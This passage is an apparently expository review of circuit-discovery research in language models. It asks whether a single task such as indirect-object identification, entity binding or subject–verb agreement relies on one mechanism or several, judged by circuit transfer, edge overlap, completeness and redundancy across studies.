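Building the simplification from more varied data might help, for example by including deeply nested strings in the data used for clustering. But a feature that matters on new inputs may account for very little of the variation in the activations, so a method that keeps only the directions with the most variation could still discard it. More data also wouldn't fix problems caused by one-hot attention, because that change to the model doesn't depend on any sample of strings.

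## Whether one task has one mechanism

A circuit found on some of a task's prompts shows how the model does the whole task only if the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Experiments with DoubleIO and the greater-than variants tested this by running an existing circuit on new prompts. A more direct test is to find a separate circuit for each kind of prompt and compare the circuits. Three teams did this in 2026 and concluded that one task can involve several mechanisms or circuits, though some of their evidence is weaker than it looks.

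### One ranking for the whole dataset

Most automated methods score each edge on each prompt by estimating how much the model's preference for the right answer depends on that edge. They then average the scores over the dataset, rank the edges by the size of the average, and keep enough of the top ones to reach a target faithfulness, usually at least 80%. Rai and colleagues point out that no step checks whether the model processes all the prompts the same way, and that the search can return only one circuit even if the model processes them differently.

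Suppose a dataset has two kinds of prompt, A and B, which rely on different edges:

| Edge | Effect on A | Effect on B | Average with 50% A | Average with 95% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used only for A | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Used only for B | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Minor, used for both | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Helps on A, harms on B | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.54 |

If the circuit has room for only two edges, an even mix of A and B prompts gives a circuit with the first two, which belong to different mechanisms and never work together. The last edge is left out, although it matters on every prompt. When 95% of the prompts are A, the circuit contains the first and last edges, and the mechanism for B is missing.

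### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues built mixtures like this from four tasks: IOI, addition, sequence completion (continuing a repeated list of names) and entity binding. An entity-binding prompt lists objects and their containers and then asks what one container holds. For example, it might put medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and end with "Box D contains the". For each pair of tasks, the team ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts from one task, on 600 from the other, and on 300 of each. Every circuit had 5% of the model's edges. These are the normalised faithfulness scores for addition and entity binding in Llama-3.1 8B:

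| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, and the addition circuit does worse on entity binding than an empty circuit. The circuit from the mixture does well on both. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the one for addition, 55% only in the one for entity binding, and 2% in neither. The mixture circuit looks like a union of two mechanisms, but you couldn't tell this from its scores.

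In GPT-2 small, the sequence-completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion. A circuit found on an even mixture of prompts from the two tasks scored 0.63 on both. When IOI made up only 30% of the prompts, the mixed circuit still reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score on IOI. A slower method that ablates each edge directly gave the same pattern.

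Merging doesn't always happen. With EAP, a cruder relative of EAP-IG, the mixed circuit for addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone. Rai and colleagues therefore say that a search can merge mechanisms without the score revealing it, not that every search does. Merging is probably easier in large circuits. Llama has roughly a million edges, and 5% of them is about 50,000, which leaves plenty of room for two mechanisms. A circuit of only 68 edges, like the one Conmy and colleagues found for year completion, might have room for only one.

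Nobody regards addition and entity binding as one task. The experiment shows that a high score can't rule out a mixture, but it doesn't show that the datasets researchers normally use are mixtures.

### Variants of one task

To find out, Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of the four tasks. Some are more complex (three people instead of two), some change the syntax (passive instead of active), and some change the subject matter ("Person X" and "Person Y" instead of Mary and John). They found a circuit on each variant and tried it on others that differed in only one of these respects. But the passive variant changes more than they intended. It ends with John being given a drink "by", so the missing name is the giver's and the task is no longer to identify the indirect object.

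They call a transfer from variant i to variant j a failure when

(score of j's own circuit on j) − (score of i's circuit on j) > noise floor

To estimate the noise floor, they draw two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts, score the variant's own circuit on both, and note the difference. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the value that only 5% of the differences exceed. The floor for a pair of variants is the larger of their two values. The median for a single variant was 0.056. One pair had a floor of about 1.22, too high for any failure to show, so they excluded it. That left 136 pairs across three models:

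| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer in both directions. But 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, mostly because its eight variants can be paired in 28 ways, so the totals reflect that task more than circuits in general.

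Each of those eight variants lists eight objects in eight boxes, and they differ only in which box the prompt asks about. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first box scores 0.27 on prompts about the eighth, while the eighth box's own circuit scores 0.93 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) Edge overlap between circuits falls gradually, from 0.60 to 0.76 for neighbouring boxes to 0.41 for the first and eighth. The position of the answer clearly affects which parts of the model matter, but the gradual shift suggests mechanisms whose contributions vary with position more than it suggests a separate mechanism for each box. Rai and colleagues cite earlier work that found three interacting mechanisms for entity binding.

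The eighth box's circuit transfers to the first, so this large drop doesn't count as a two-way failure. The table below lists the seven pairs that fail both ways. The second number in each cell is the score of the variant's own circuit.

| Variants (first / second) | Model | First circuit on second variant | Second circuit on first variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names / letter labels | GPT-2 small | 0.56 (own 0.83) | 0.60 (own 0.73) |
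| Names / letter labels | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.78 (own 0.92) | 0.79 (own 0.90) |
| Names / letter labels | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.76 (own 0.84) | 0.66 (own 0.93) |
| Three people / extra mention of the recipient | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.91 (own 0.98) | 0.73 (own 0.98) |
| First box / eighth box | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.52 (own 0.91) | 0.79 (own 0.97) |
| Third box / eighth box | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 (own 0.93) | 0.96 (own 1.08) |
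| Fourth box / eighth box | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 (own 0.93) | 0.92 (own 0.98) |

Rai and colleagues treat these as their strongest evidence for separate mechanisms, but some of it is weak. On prompts about the third box, the borrowed circuit scores 0.96, which is closer to a perfect 1 than the 1.08 of the circuit it supposedly falls short of. On prompts about the fourth box, the shortfall is 0.059, just above the floor of 0.053. The switch from names to letters is more convincing because transfer fails in both directions in all three models. The failure also makes sense, since the answer changes from a first name to a letter following the word "Person".

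The noise floor measures how much a fixed circuit's score changes with new test prompts, but not how much the circuit itself would change if the team repeated the search on new prompts of the same kind. A better control would be a second circuit found on the same variant. If that circuit fell short by a similar amount, the failures would be weak evidence of a difference between variants.

### What one-way transfer could mean

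Of the 136 pairs, 86 transfer in one direction only. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may contain the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap. Some cases fit containment well. In Llama, the circuit for IOI sentences with three people scores 0.98 on sentences with two, higher than the two-person circuit's own score of 0.90. The two-person circuit scores only 0.57 on sentences with three people. A mechanism that can track three names can presumably track two, so the same mechanism might handle both kinds of sentence, with some of its parts unused on the easier ones.

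Another possibility is that the search worked better on one dataset than on the other. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI sentences that put the repeated name first scores 0.85 on the passive variant, while the passive variant's own circuit scores only 0.52 there. The passive circuit does not transfer to the first dataset, so the pair counts as one-way. But this is poor evidence for two mechanisms, because the first circuit seems to contain most of the edges that matter for passive sentences, and the search on passive sentences missed many of them.

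The rule also counts only shortfalls as failures. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the two-object circuit scores 1.11. The rule counts this as a successful transfer, although the circuit's effect is about twice the model's. S2 hacking produced the same kind of overshoot on DoubleIO, where it meant that the circuit was missing something the model does. Some of the 43 two-way transfers may therefore include failures.

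Addition and sequence completion had no two-way failures, so changing the wording of a task or making it harder doesn't always bring in a new mechanism. The two one-way results for addition are hardly failures either, since no circuit fell short by more than about 0.03. But neither successful transfer nor a good score on a mixture establishes that a task has a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues cite work by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, who found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm. If every variant of addition uses the same collection, circuits for the whole collection will transfer perfectly.

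Edge overlap is harder to interpret than transfer. Different circuits can do the same job, so low overlap alone proves little. The pairs that fail both ways have a median overlap of 0.45, compared with 0.54 for the pairs that transfer both ways. Both figures are much closer to the 0.58 overlap between circuits from two halves of the same variant than to the 0.026 overlap between two random sets of edges of that size. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and for adding three have an overlap of only 0.36, lower than in most of the failed pairs, yet each matches the other's score on both variants.

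*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that rate text, reports overlap alongside a baseline of this kind. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B's circuits for the original and reworded instructions had an edge overlap of 74.9%. Circuits from two halves of the same data overlapped by 65–70%. Fresh prompts with the old wording therefore changed the circuit at least as much as the rewording did, so the 74.9% overlap doesn't by itself show that the model is sensitive to wording.

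### Sorting the prompts before the search

If a dataset may contain several mechanisms, an obvious remedy is to sort the prompts first and find one circuit per group. Rai and colleagues call this data-driven circuit discovery. Their version works as follows:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs, and record only which edges are in it.
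3. Compress these long lists of edges to 20 numbers per prompt, and group prompts whose numbers are similar.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The grouping method does not use task or variant labels. Even so, on mixtures of different tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task, in all three models. The circuits from these groups scored well on their own task and mostly near zero on the others. Circuits from random groups of the same sizes performed about equally well on all the tasks.

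The results are weaker within a task. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, the grouping kept the two variants mostly apart, and in four of those pairs the resulting circuits clearly divided the prompts between them. Random groups showed some division for two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the groups weren't consistently better than random ones. The team had to set the number of groups by hand to match the number of variants. When a standard statistical rule set the number instead, the method typically found ten groups where there were only two or three variants.

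A clean split between groups of prompts isn't evidence of separate mechanisms either. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, although the circuit for each also works on the other. The method apparently detects any consistent difference in how the model processes the prompts, including differences that don't affect how it computes the answer. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses to be tested by trying each group's circuit on the others.

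### Templates in subject–verb agreement

Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and compared every pair. They used CEAP, their refinement of EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the altered prompt to the original in small steps. EAP-IG weights every step equally, while CEAP weights each step by how much the edge's activation changes. A new sample of prompts changes the circuit less with CEAP than with EAP-IG, or at least no more, so differences between templates are less likely to be noise.

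On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly overlapped between groups. The overlap within groups provides a baseline, which makes the low overlap between groups stronger evidence that circuits depend on the template than it would be alone. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and year completion, and in Pythia-160M. The IOI result for GPT-2 small is less secure, because the circuits still missed the faithfulness target with 6,000 edges, about a fifth of the model's edges.

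A circuit found on a prompt from one template can fail on a prompt from another. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb should agree with "senators". After "The teachers the parent", it should agree with "parent", as in "The teachers the parent likes". The circuits for these prompts have 712 and 754 edges and share 164. On the second prompt, the model gives the right verb form 0.12 more probability than the wrong one. With the circuit from the first prompt, the wrong form gets 0.22 more probability than the right one.

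Wu and colleagues conclude that the borrowed circuit pushes the model in the wrong direction, but its score of −0.22 may have a simpler explanation, which is that the circuit carries no information about the parent. The activations outside the circuit come from "The teachers the parents", which requires the other verb form, so even an empty circuit would favour the wrong answer. The circuit from the second prompt gives a difference of 0.26 on the first prompt, compared with the model's 0.35, so even for this pair the circuit transfers partly in one direction.

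Wu and colleagues argue that because circuits depend on templates and a task can take countless forms, a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal". They also warn that adjusting a circuit to control a model's behaviour has unpredictable effects on unseen templates. The warning is sound, but the first conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Many templates can share a circuit, and the fifteen sentence patterns in their agreement dataset produced two main groups. If two or three circuits covered every pattern, a full account of the task would be possible, though longer than people hoped.

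Work on the same task in another model suggests a shared mechanism. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues studied Pythia-1B, a somewhat larger model, on sentences like "The key to the cabinet is" in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026). They reduced the circuit, partly by hand, to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons act at the subject and strengthen the signal for singular or plural, the head carries that signal to the end of the phrase, and the other eight neurons adjust the verb.

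They then tested the circuit on other kinds of sentences. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when the circuit's activations are replaced with averages. For sufficiency, the circuit's activations are instead replaced with those from the same sentence with a subject of the opposite number. Sufficiency is the resulting shift in preference towards the other verb form, as a share of the shift caused by changing the subject itself.

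| Sentences | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "The guard near the doctors" (the original kind) | 78% | 83% |
| "The guard that liked the doctor" | 86% | 89% |
| "The guard that the doctor liked" | 76% | 80% |
| "The guard" | 67% | 78% |
| 80 sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

The Wikipedia sentences matter most here because they didn't come from a template. However, the circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Yao and colleagues don't consider the circuit the complete mechanism, since another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the signal.

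The two studies may be compatible. In every sentence that Yao and colleagues tested, the verb agrees with the main subject near the start. In five of Wu and colleagues' fifteen patterns, it agrees with a second noun, like "parent" above. If Wu and colleagues' two groups follow that division, GPT-2 small may have one mechanism for main subjects and another for subjects inside a clause. Pythia-1B could have the same two mechanisms, in which case Yao and colleagues' tests would have reached only the first. A researcher could check this by testing the 18 neurons and the head, at the matching positions, on sentences like "The teachers the parent".

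### Sparse training as a remedy

Wu and colleagues regard separate circuits for one task as a flaw in the model, since a person can handle all the templates with one algorithm. They therefore asked whether a different kind of training would make the circuits merge. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* had shown that models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero have smaller circuits. The circuits might be smaller because a model with so few connections can't form a separate mechanism for each template.

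They tested this on two tasks in Python code, closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark and telling what follows "else" from what follows "elif". The table gives the average overlap between circuits from different templates:

| Model | Quotation marks | else / elif |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (dense) model | 0.369 | 0.393 |
| Sparse, 14.8 million non-zero weights | 0.306 | 0.363 |
| Sparse, 3.7 million | 0.312 | 0.392 |
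| Sparse, 0.9 million | 0.342 | 0.450 |

Wu and colleagues found no strong evidence that sparse training solves the problem. Overlap rose as the sparse models lost weights, but the sparse model whose loss was closest to the dense model's, with 3.7 million weights, had no more overlap than the dense model on either task. Overlap between the circuits for the two different tasks also rose with sparsity, by a comparable amount. A model with fewer weights may have to use the same ones for many purposes, without merging any algorithms. Wu and colleagues left open whether merged algorithms or this reuse of weights explains the rise.

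### One circuit per prompt

If a task is too broad a unit, researchers can explain single prompts and then look for families among them. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* describes a way to explain a prompt with one run of the model and no altered prompts. A head attends from one token to another because of what earlier components have written into the residual stream. The method removes these contributions one at a time, most important first, until the head's attention drops below a threshold. The removed contributions are the ones that caused the attention. Repeating this for the heads that wrote them traces a circuit back through the model. For IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits average 85 nodes and 154 edges.

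The team grouped the IOI prompts by how similar their circuits were, comparing the signals as well as the edges. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with sentences like "Mary and John ... John" in one group and "John and Mary ... John" in the other. The fifteen wordings made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed a larger number of smaller groups, which followed the wording. A researcher who studied only GPT-2 small might have concluded that wording doesn't matter for IOI.

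In GPT-2 small, the name mover head 9.9 copies the name in both groups of prompts but receives different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. An S-inhibition head writes a matching signal at the last word, and the match makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". This can't work when the right name comes first, and the model then relies on more general cues about parallel or repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and the team calls them suggestive. If the descriptions are right, the second-item signal is a shortcut that is missing from the three-step account.

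IOI circuits for different languages also partly overlap. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits clustered first by the order of the names in the prompt and then by language. The English, Spanish, French and Portuguese circuits used many of the same components but often different signals. Circuits for more closely related languages were more alike, but this pattern is tentative because it rests on only six pairs of languages.

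Rai and colleagues also compared the two name orders in GPT-2 small, with less clear-cut results. The circuit from sentences with the repeated name first scored 0.55 on the other order, close to the 0.59 of that order's own circuit, but the reverse transfer failed. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a mechanism. Their circuits specify which components are connected, so one circuit can serve both orders even if the connections carry different signals. GPT-2 small may therefore have one mechanism for both orders if a mechanism is defined by its connections, but it has two if the definition includes what the heads send each other.

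*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* proposes explaining individual prompts instead of seeking one circuit for the task, and summarising each prompt family by its most typical circuit, the one closest on average to the rest. *Query Circuits* (2025), which also explains single prompts, suggests that circuits may also have a common core. For one randomly chosen prompt, the circuits for different phrasings and a circuit for the broader capability all shared 66 of their roughly 500 edges. One prompt is limited evidence, but a shared core of that size would fit the cases in which circuits transfer only partly.

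Explaining single prompts avoids blending mechanisms, but it makes the claim even narrower, because a circuit traced on one sentence is no evidence about the next. Researchers can use the families to generalise, provided they can tell which family a new sentence belongs to before tracing it. In GPT-2 small, they can tell just by checking which name comes first. In Pythia-160M, the families follow the wording, so a sentence with new wording might belong to any of them or to none.

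## Different circuits that carry out the same computation

Finding different circuits on two kinds of prompt shows that the model has two mechanisms only if each search found the circuit the model uses, and not just one of many that would have scored as well. The general claim about IOI also assumes that the search found the circuit the model uses (premise 4), which can be false even if the model processes every prompt the same way.

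### Completeness

Wang and colleagues give the example of a model M with two identical but separate circuits, C1 and C2. Either circuit is enough to produce the right answer (a logical OR), so C1 alone is perfectly faithful but is only half of the mechanism.

Their completeness criterion is meant to catch this. A circuit C is complete if, for every set K of its components, the gap

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

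is small, where F is the average logit difference. In the example, let K be all of C1. Nothing is left of the circuit, so it can't do the task, but the model still has C2 and does the task as well as before. The gap is large, so C1 is incomplete.

Even if each head counts only once, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. A greedy search that built up K one component at a time found the gap of 3.09 for the published IOI circuit. This gap is 87% of the model's logit difference, and a larger gap is worse. The circuit's faithfulness score is also 87%, but that is a coincidence. The simpler 13-head circuit failed even the easier tests with random sets and whole groups of heads.

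The imaginary model could also lead to the opposite mistake. Suppose a search on active sentences returns C1 and a search on passive sentences returns C2. Because the circuits share no edges, a researcher might conclude that the model uses a separate mechanism for each kind of sentence, when it runs both circuits on every sentence. Testing each circuit on the other kind of sentence would reveal the mistake, because both would work.

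### Small networks with many explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Eighty-five of its subgraphs gave the correct output for every input when run alone.

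Méloux and colleagues then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and a neuron's activations may fit several gates. The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent readings each. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and, by swapping activations, looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

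XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from small amounts of noise, so D contains the whole task, as it does for modular addition. Covering the whole task therefore doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. The median number of circuit readings also rose with network size, from 38 with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which use the same weights for many tasks.

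Méloux and colleagues note that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation only has to predict behaviour or help people control it. Uniqueness does matter for a general mechanism claim whenever explanations that agree on D make different predictions on other inputs. Their counts shouldn't be applied to language models, because four inputs with yes-or-no answers constrain an explanation far less than thousands of prompts with graded outputs do.

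In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found similar redundancy among neurons in small pretrained language models, using two-step questions. One question leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba" in this example) to the final answer ("Scar"). Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where replacing the whole group's activations changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do so alone. This is redundancy in which neurons can change an answer, which isn't quite the same as redundancy in which neurons produce it.

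### Two IOI circuits with little in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 small for a faithful IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. They set everything outside a circuit to zero and counted how often the right name scored higher than the wrong one.

| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy of the circuit alone | Accuracy of the model without it |
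|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. They conclude that the model uses several distinct mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation.

The last column is evidence against that conclusion. Removing A's edges leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place. If A and B were independent, like C1 and C2, the model should still do the task, but its accuracy falls to about chance. Either B depends on the 96 shared edges, or edges outside both circuits interfere once A is removed.

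Another of their results suggests that shared edges matter a great deal. In 20 searches with the penalty, 11 edges appeared in every circuit, whereas 20 random sets of edges would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 edges alone chose the right name more than 90% of the time, so much of the variation between circuits is in edges that add little to this score.

Chen and colleagues reduced the 11 edges to three, which still got 86.7% of the sentences right. The three form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head 10.7, then to the output. This is surprising because head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the right name in the intact model. Chen and colleagues don't explain how the chain works. One plausible explanation is that the chain gives the head no information about where to attend, so the head should attend to every token equally and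 suppress each name in proportion to how often it occurs. It would then suppress "John", which occurs twice, more than the right name, which occurs once. If that is right, the chain should lose its preference on DoubleIO sentences, where both names occur twice. It would also mean that a circuit on its own can do the task in a way the intact model doesn't.

When Chen and colleagues banned all three edges, their search no longer found good circuits for IOI as a whole, but it did find them for each name order separately. They take this as evidence that the three edges seem indispensable only because the dataset pools both orders. However, handling a single order is also an easier task. If the right name always comes first, a circuit can succeed by outputting the first name, without detecting any repetition. Testing these circuits on the other order would show whether they do this.

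The amount of variation also depends on the search's objective. Chen and colleagues compared IOI circuits that Edge Pruning found from different random starting points. The lowest overlap between two circuits was 6% when the search only had to favour the right answer, and 34% when it had to match the model's whole output distribution. Matching the whole distribution seems the better target for an explanation of the model.

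They also prove that faithful circuits with little overlap exist under certain assumptions. The proof leaves out normalisation layers and assumes that each edge adds a fixed amount to the final logits. Forty edges have about a trillion subsets, so many subsets must have nearly the same total. If the model's top answer leads by a margin γ, any circuit whose logits all stay within γ/2 of the model's gives the same answer. The assumption that edges contribute additively is doubtful for IOI, where a name mover attends to "Mary" only because of the S-inhibition heads' output.

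### Copying common and rare words

Makou and colleagues compared circuits on a task where there is little reason to expect a model's method to change. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The correct next word is the target. They drew the words from four bands of training-data frequency, matched for word length. A control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three fresh samples for each of the five conditions in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

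| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

In the largest model, the overlap between circuits from different bands was 0.366, only slightly lower than the 0.385 between circuits from repeated searches on the same band. The band therefore has only a small effect on which edges ACDC selects, and the low overlap between bands is weak evidence of specialised circuits. Circuits from repeated searches on the same band also worked as well on one another's prompts as on their own.

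Edges that appeared in all five conditions were not enough to do the task well, reaching only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. Edges that appeared in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model above 70M. This is probably because the model has interchangeable routes and ACDC keeps different ones each time. Requiring an edge to appear in every condition would then discard most of these routes, while requiring three would leave enough of them to do the task.

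Makou and colleagues also report that adding a band's specific edges to the strict core helped other bands 81–97% as much as it helped that band. This is weaker evidence than the accuracies in the table, which come from testing complete circuits on other conditions. In all five models, the gain on a band's own prompts equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, so the added edges seem to include everything in that band's circuit outside the core, much of which other bands share.

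In a test that didn't use the circuits, Makou and colleagues ran the full model on a sequence from one band and replaced its residual stream at the last position with the stream from another sequence. In models with more than 70M parameters, the model then gave the other sequence's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether that sequence came from the same band. These results are for the layer where swaps worked best, such as layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, where the stream may already contain the answer. They show that the model represents the answer in the same form for common and rare words, but are weaker evidence that it finds the answer in the same way.

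### Could the tests have found a difference?

To check that their method could detect two mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two known rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model had to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the rest of the context and look up the query in a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup depended on MLP layers.

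In those six models, circuits for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The method can therefore detect mechanisms that use different parts of a model, but it might miss two mechanisms that share most of their components.

For the copying task, the team estimated an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, on a circuit's own band. They found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points, which they attribute to resampling because it disappeared with zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced accuracy in the three largest models to almost nothing, which left little advantage to measure. When they substituted average activations instead, the advantage in those models was 5 to 7 points, though it wasn't statistically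 significant. A small amount of specialisation therefore remains possible.

The full models' predictions also settled later for rare words (78–90% of the model's depth) than for common words (61–72%).

A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement also found broad transfer. Only Pythia-410M showed a statistically significant advantage on a circuit's own band (1.9 points).

### Scoring edges or whole components

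The scores above come from keeping only the edges that ACDC selected, which Makou and colleagues call edge-level evaluation. A common alternative, source-level evaluation, keeps every outgoing edge of any component that has at least one selected edge. If a head has edges to 200 later components and ACDC selected only one of them, source-level evaluation keeps all 200, and the other 199 may carry information that the selected circuit lacks.

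Switching to source-level evaluation raised the strict core's accuracy by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B. The full circuits for Pythia-1.4B can't have gained that much, since they already averaged 88% on their own conditions.

Source-level evaluation can also hide differences between circuits. If two circuits contain different edges out of the same components, the test keeps the same edges for both, so it gives them the same score. The original IOI test kept or replaced the output of whole heads, so its 87% supports a claim about a set of heads but is little evidence of which connections between them matter.

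### Overlap and transfer

Hanna and colleagues compared overlap with transfer across nine tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured transfer by running each task's circuit on every other task and dividing its score by the score of the other task's own circuit. Over all pairs, the correlation between transfer and component overlap was 0.86. This may overstate how well overlap can substitute for measuring transfer, because much of the correlation comes from easy cases in which the circuits share almost nothing and rarely transfer.

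At moderate overlap, the relationship breaks down:

| Pair of tasks | Component overlap | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a capital's country / naming a word's category | 0.58 | 0.61 from category to country, 0.2 from country to category |
| Greater-than with prices / with number sequences | 0.64 | high in both directions |

The overlap between two circuits is the same in both directions, so it can't predict a difference between the directions. It also counts every component or edge equally, although some, such as the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, matter far more than others. Hanna and colleagues suggest that researchers publish a score for each edge so that others can give the important edges more weight when comparing circuits.

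High overlap can also be misleading evidence that two circuits carry out the same computation. Li and Subramani's whole-component circuits for unrelated tasks overlap substantially because they consist largely of the same MLP layers. Among Rai and colleagues' variants of the same task, the median edge overlap was almost the same for pairs that transferred both ways (0.54) and pairs that transferred only one way (0.55).

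### One mechanism or several?

Makou and colleagues' result is compatible with the evidence that one task can have several mechanisms, because the studies varied different things. Makou and colleagues changed how common the words were but kept the form of the prompt fixed. Copying requires only matching a repeated pattern, so there is no obvious need for a separate method for rare words. Rai and colleagues changed sentence structure, the number of people, the kind of name, or the position of the answer, which can affect which cues the model can use. For example, the second-item signal seems to work in only one name order.

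The two studies' results agree on copying, where their tasks are most similar. Rai and colleagues' sequence-completion task is also a copying task, and all nine pairs of variants transferred in both directions. Together, the results suggest that copying uses much the same mechanism across many inputs, while IOI and entity binding may involve more than one.

The studies also set different standards for transfer. Rai and colleagues scored how much of the model's preference for the right answer a circuit preserved. Makou and colleagues mainly measured how often the right answer ranked first, which can stay the same while the preference weakens. Even by this measure, transfer was uneven in Pythia-1.4B, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. A rule like the one Rai and colleagues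 used might have counted some of these pairs as one-way transfer.

Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to size, since circuits for rare words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Size may also explain some of the 86 one-way transfers between task variants. A useful check would be to run several searches on each variant, as Makou and colleagues did for each band, and see whether circuits transfer worse between variants than between repeated searches on the same variant.

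### What transfer leaves open

A circuit can transfer from one kind of prompt to another even if the model uses a different mechanism for each, because the circuit may contain both mechanisms. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by mixing addition with entity binding. Large circuits are especially likely to transfer for this reason. In Hanna and colleagues' comparison, the circuit for naming a word's category was much larger than the others, and it was also moderately faithful on subject–verb agreement and gender bias.

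An effect can also transfer to new prompts because it depends little on their content. In another of Yavuz's experiments, a small language model chose a country's capital from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions, which suggested that they belonged to a general mechanism for answering questions about capitals. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, which a transfer test using only zero ablation would not have revealed. They provided a steady signal that the model depended on and showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital.

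A model can use the same edges in different ways for two kinds of prompt. Makou and colleagues' circuits include an edge at every token position or at none, so a circuit could transfer from one kind of prompt to the other even if the model uses that edge at different positions. The edge may also carry different information, as seems to happen with GPT-2 small's head 9.9, depending on whether the name it copies comes first or second. Detecting such differences requires swapping what individual edges carry at particular positions, in layers before the answer has formed.
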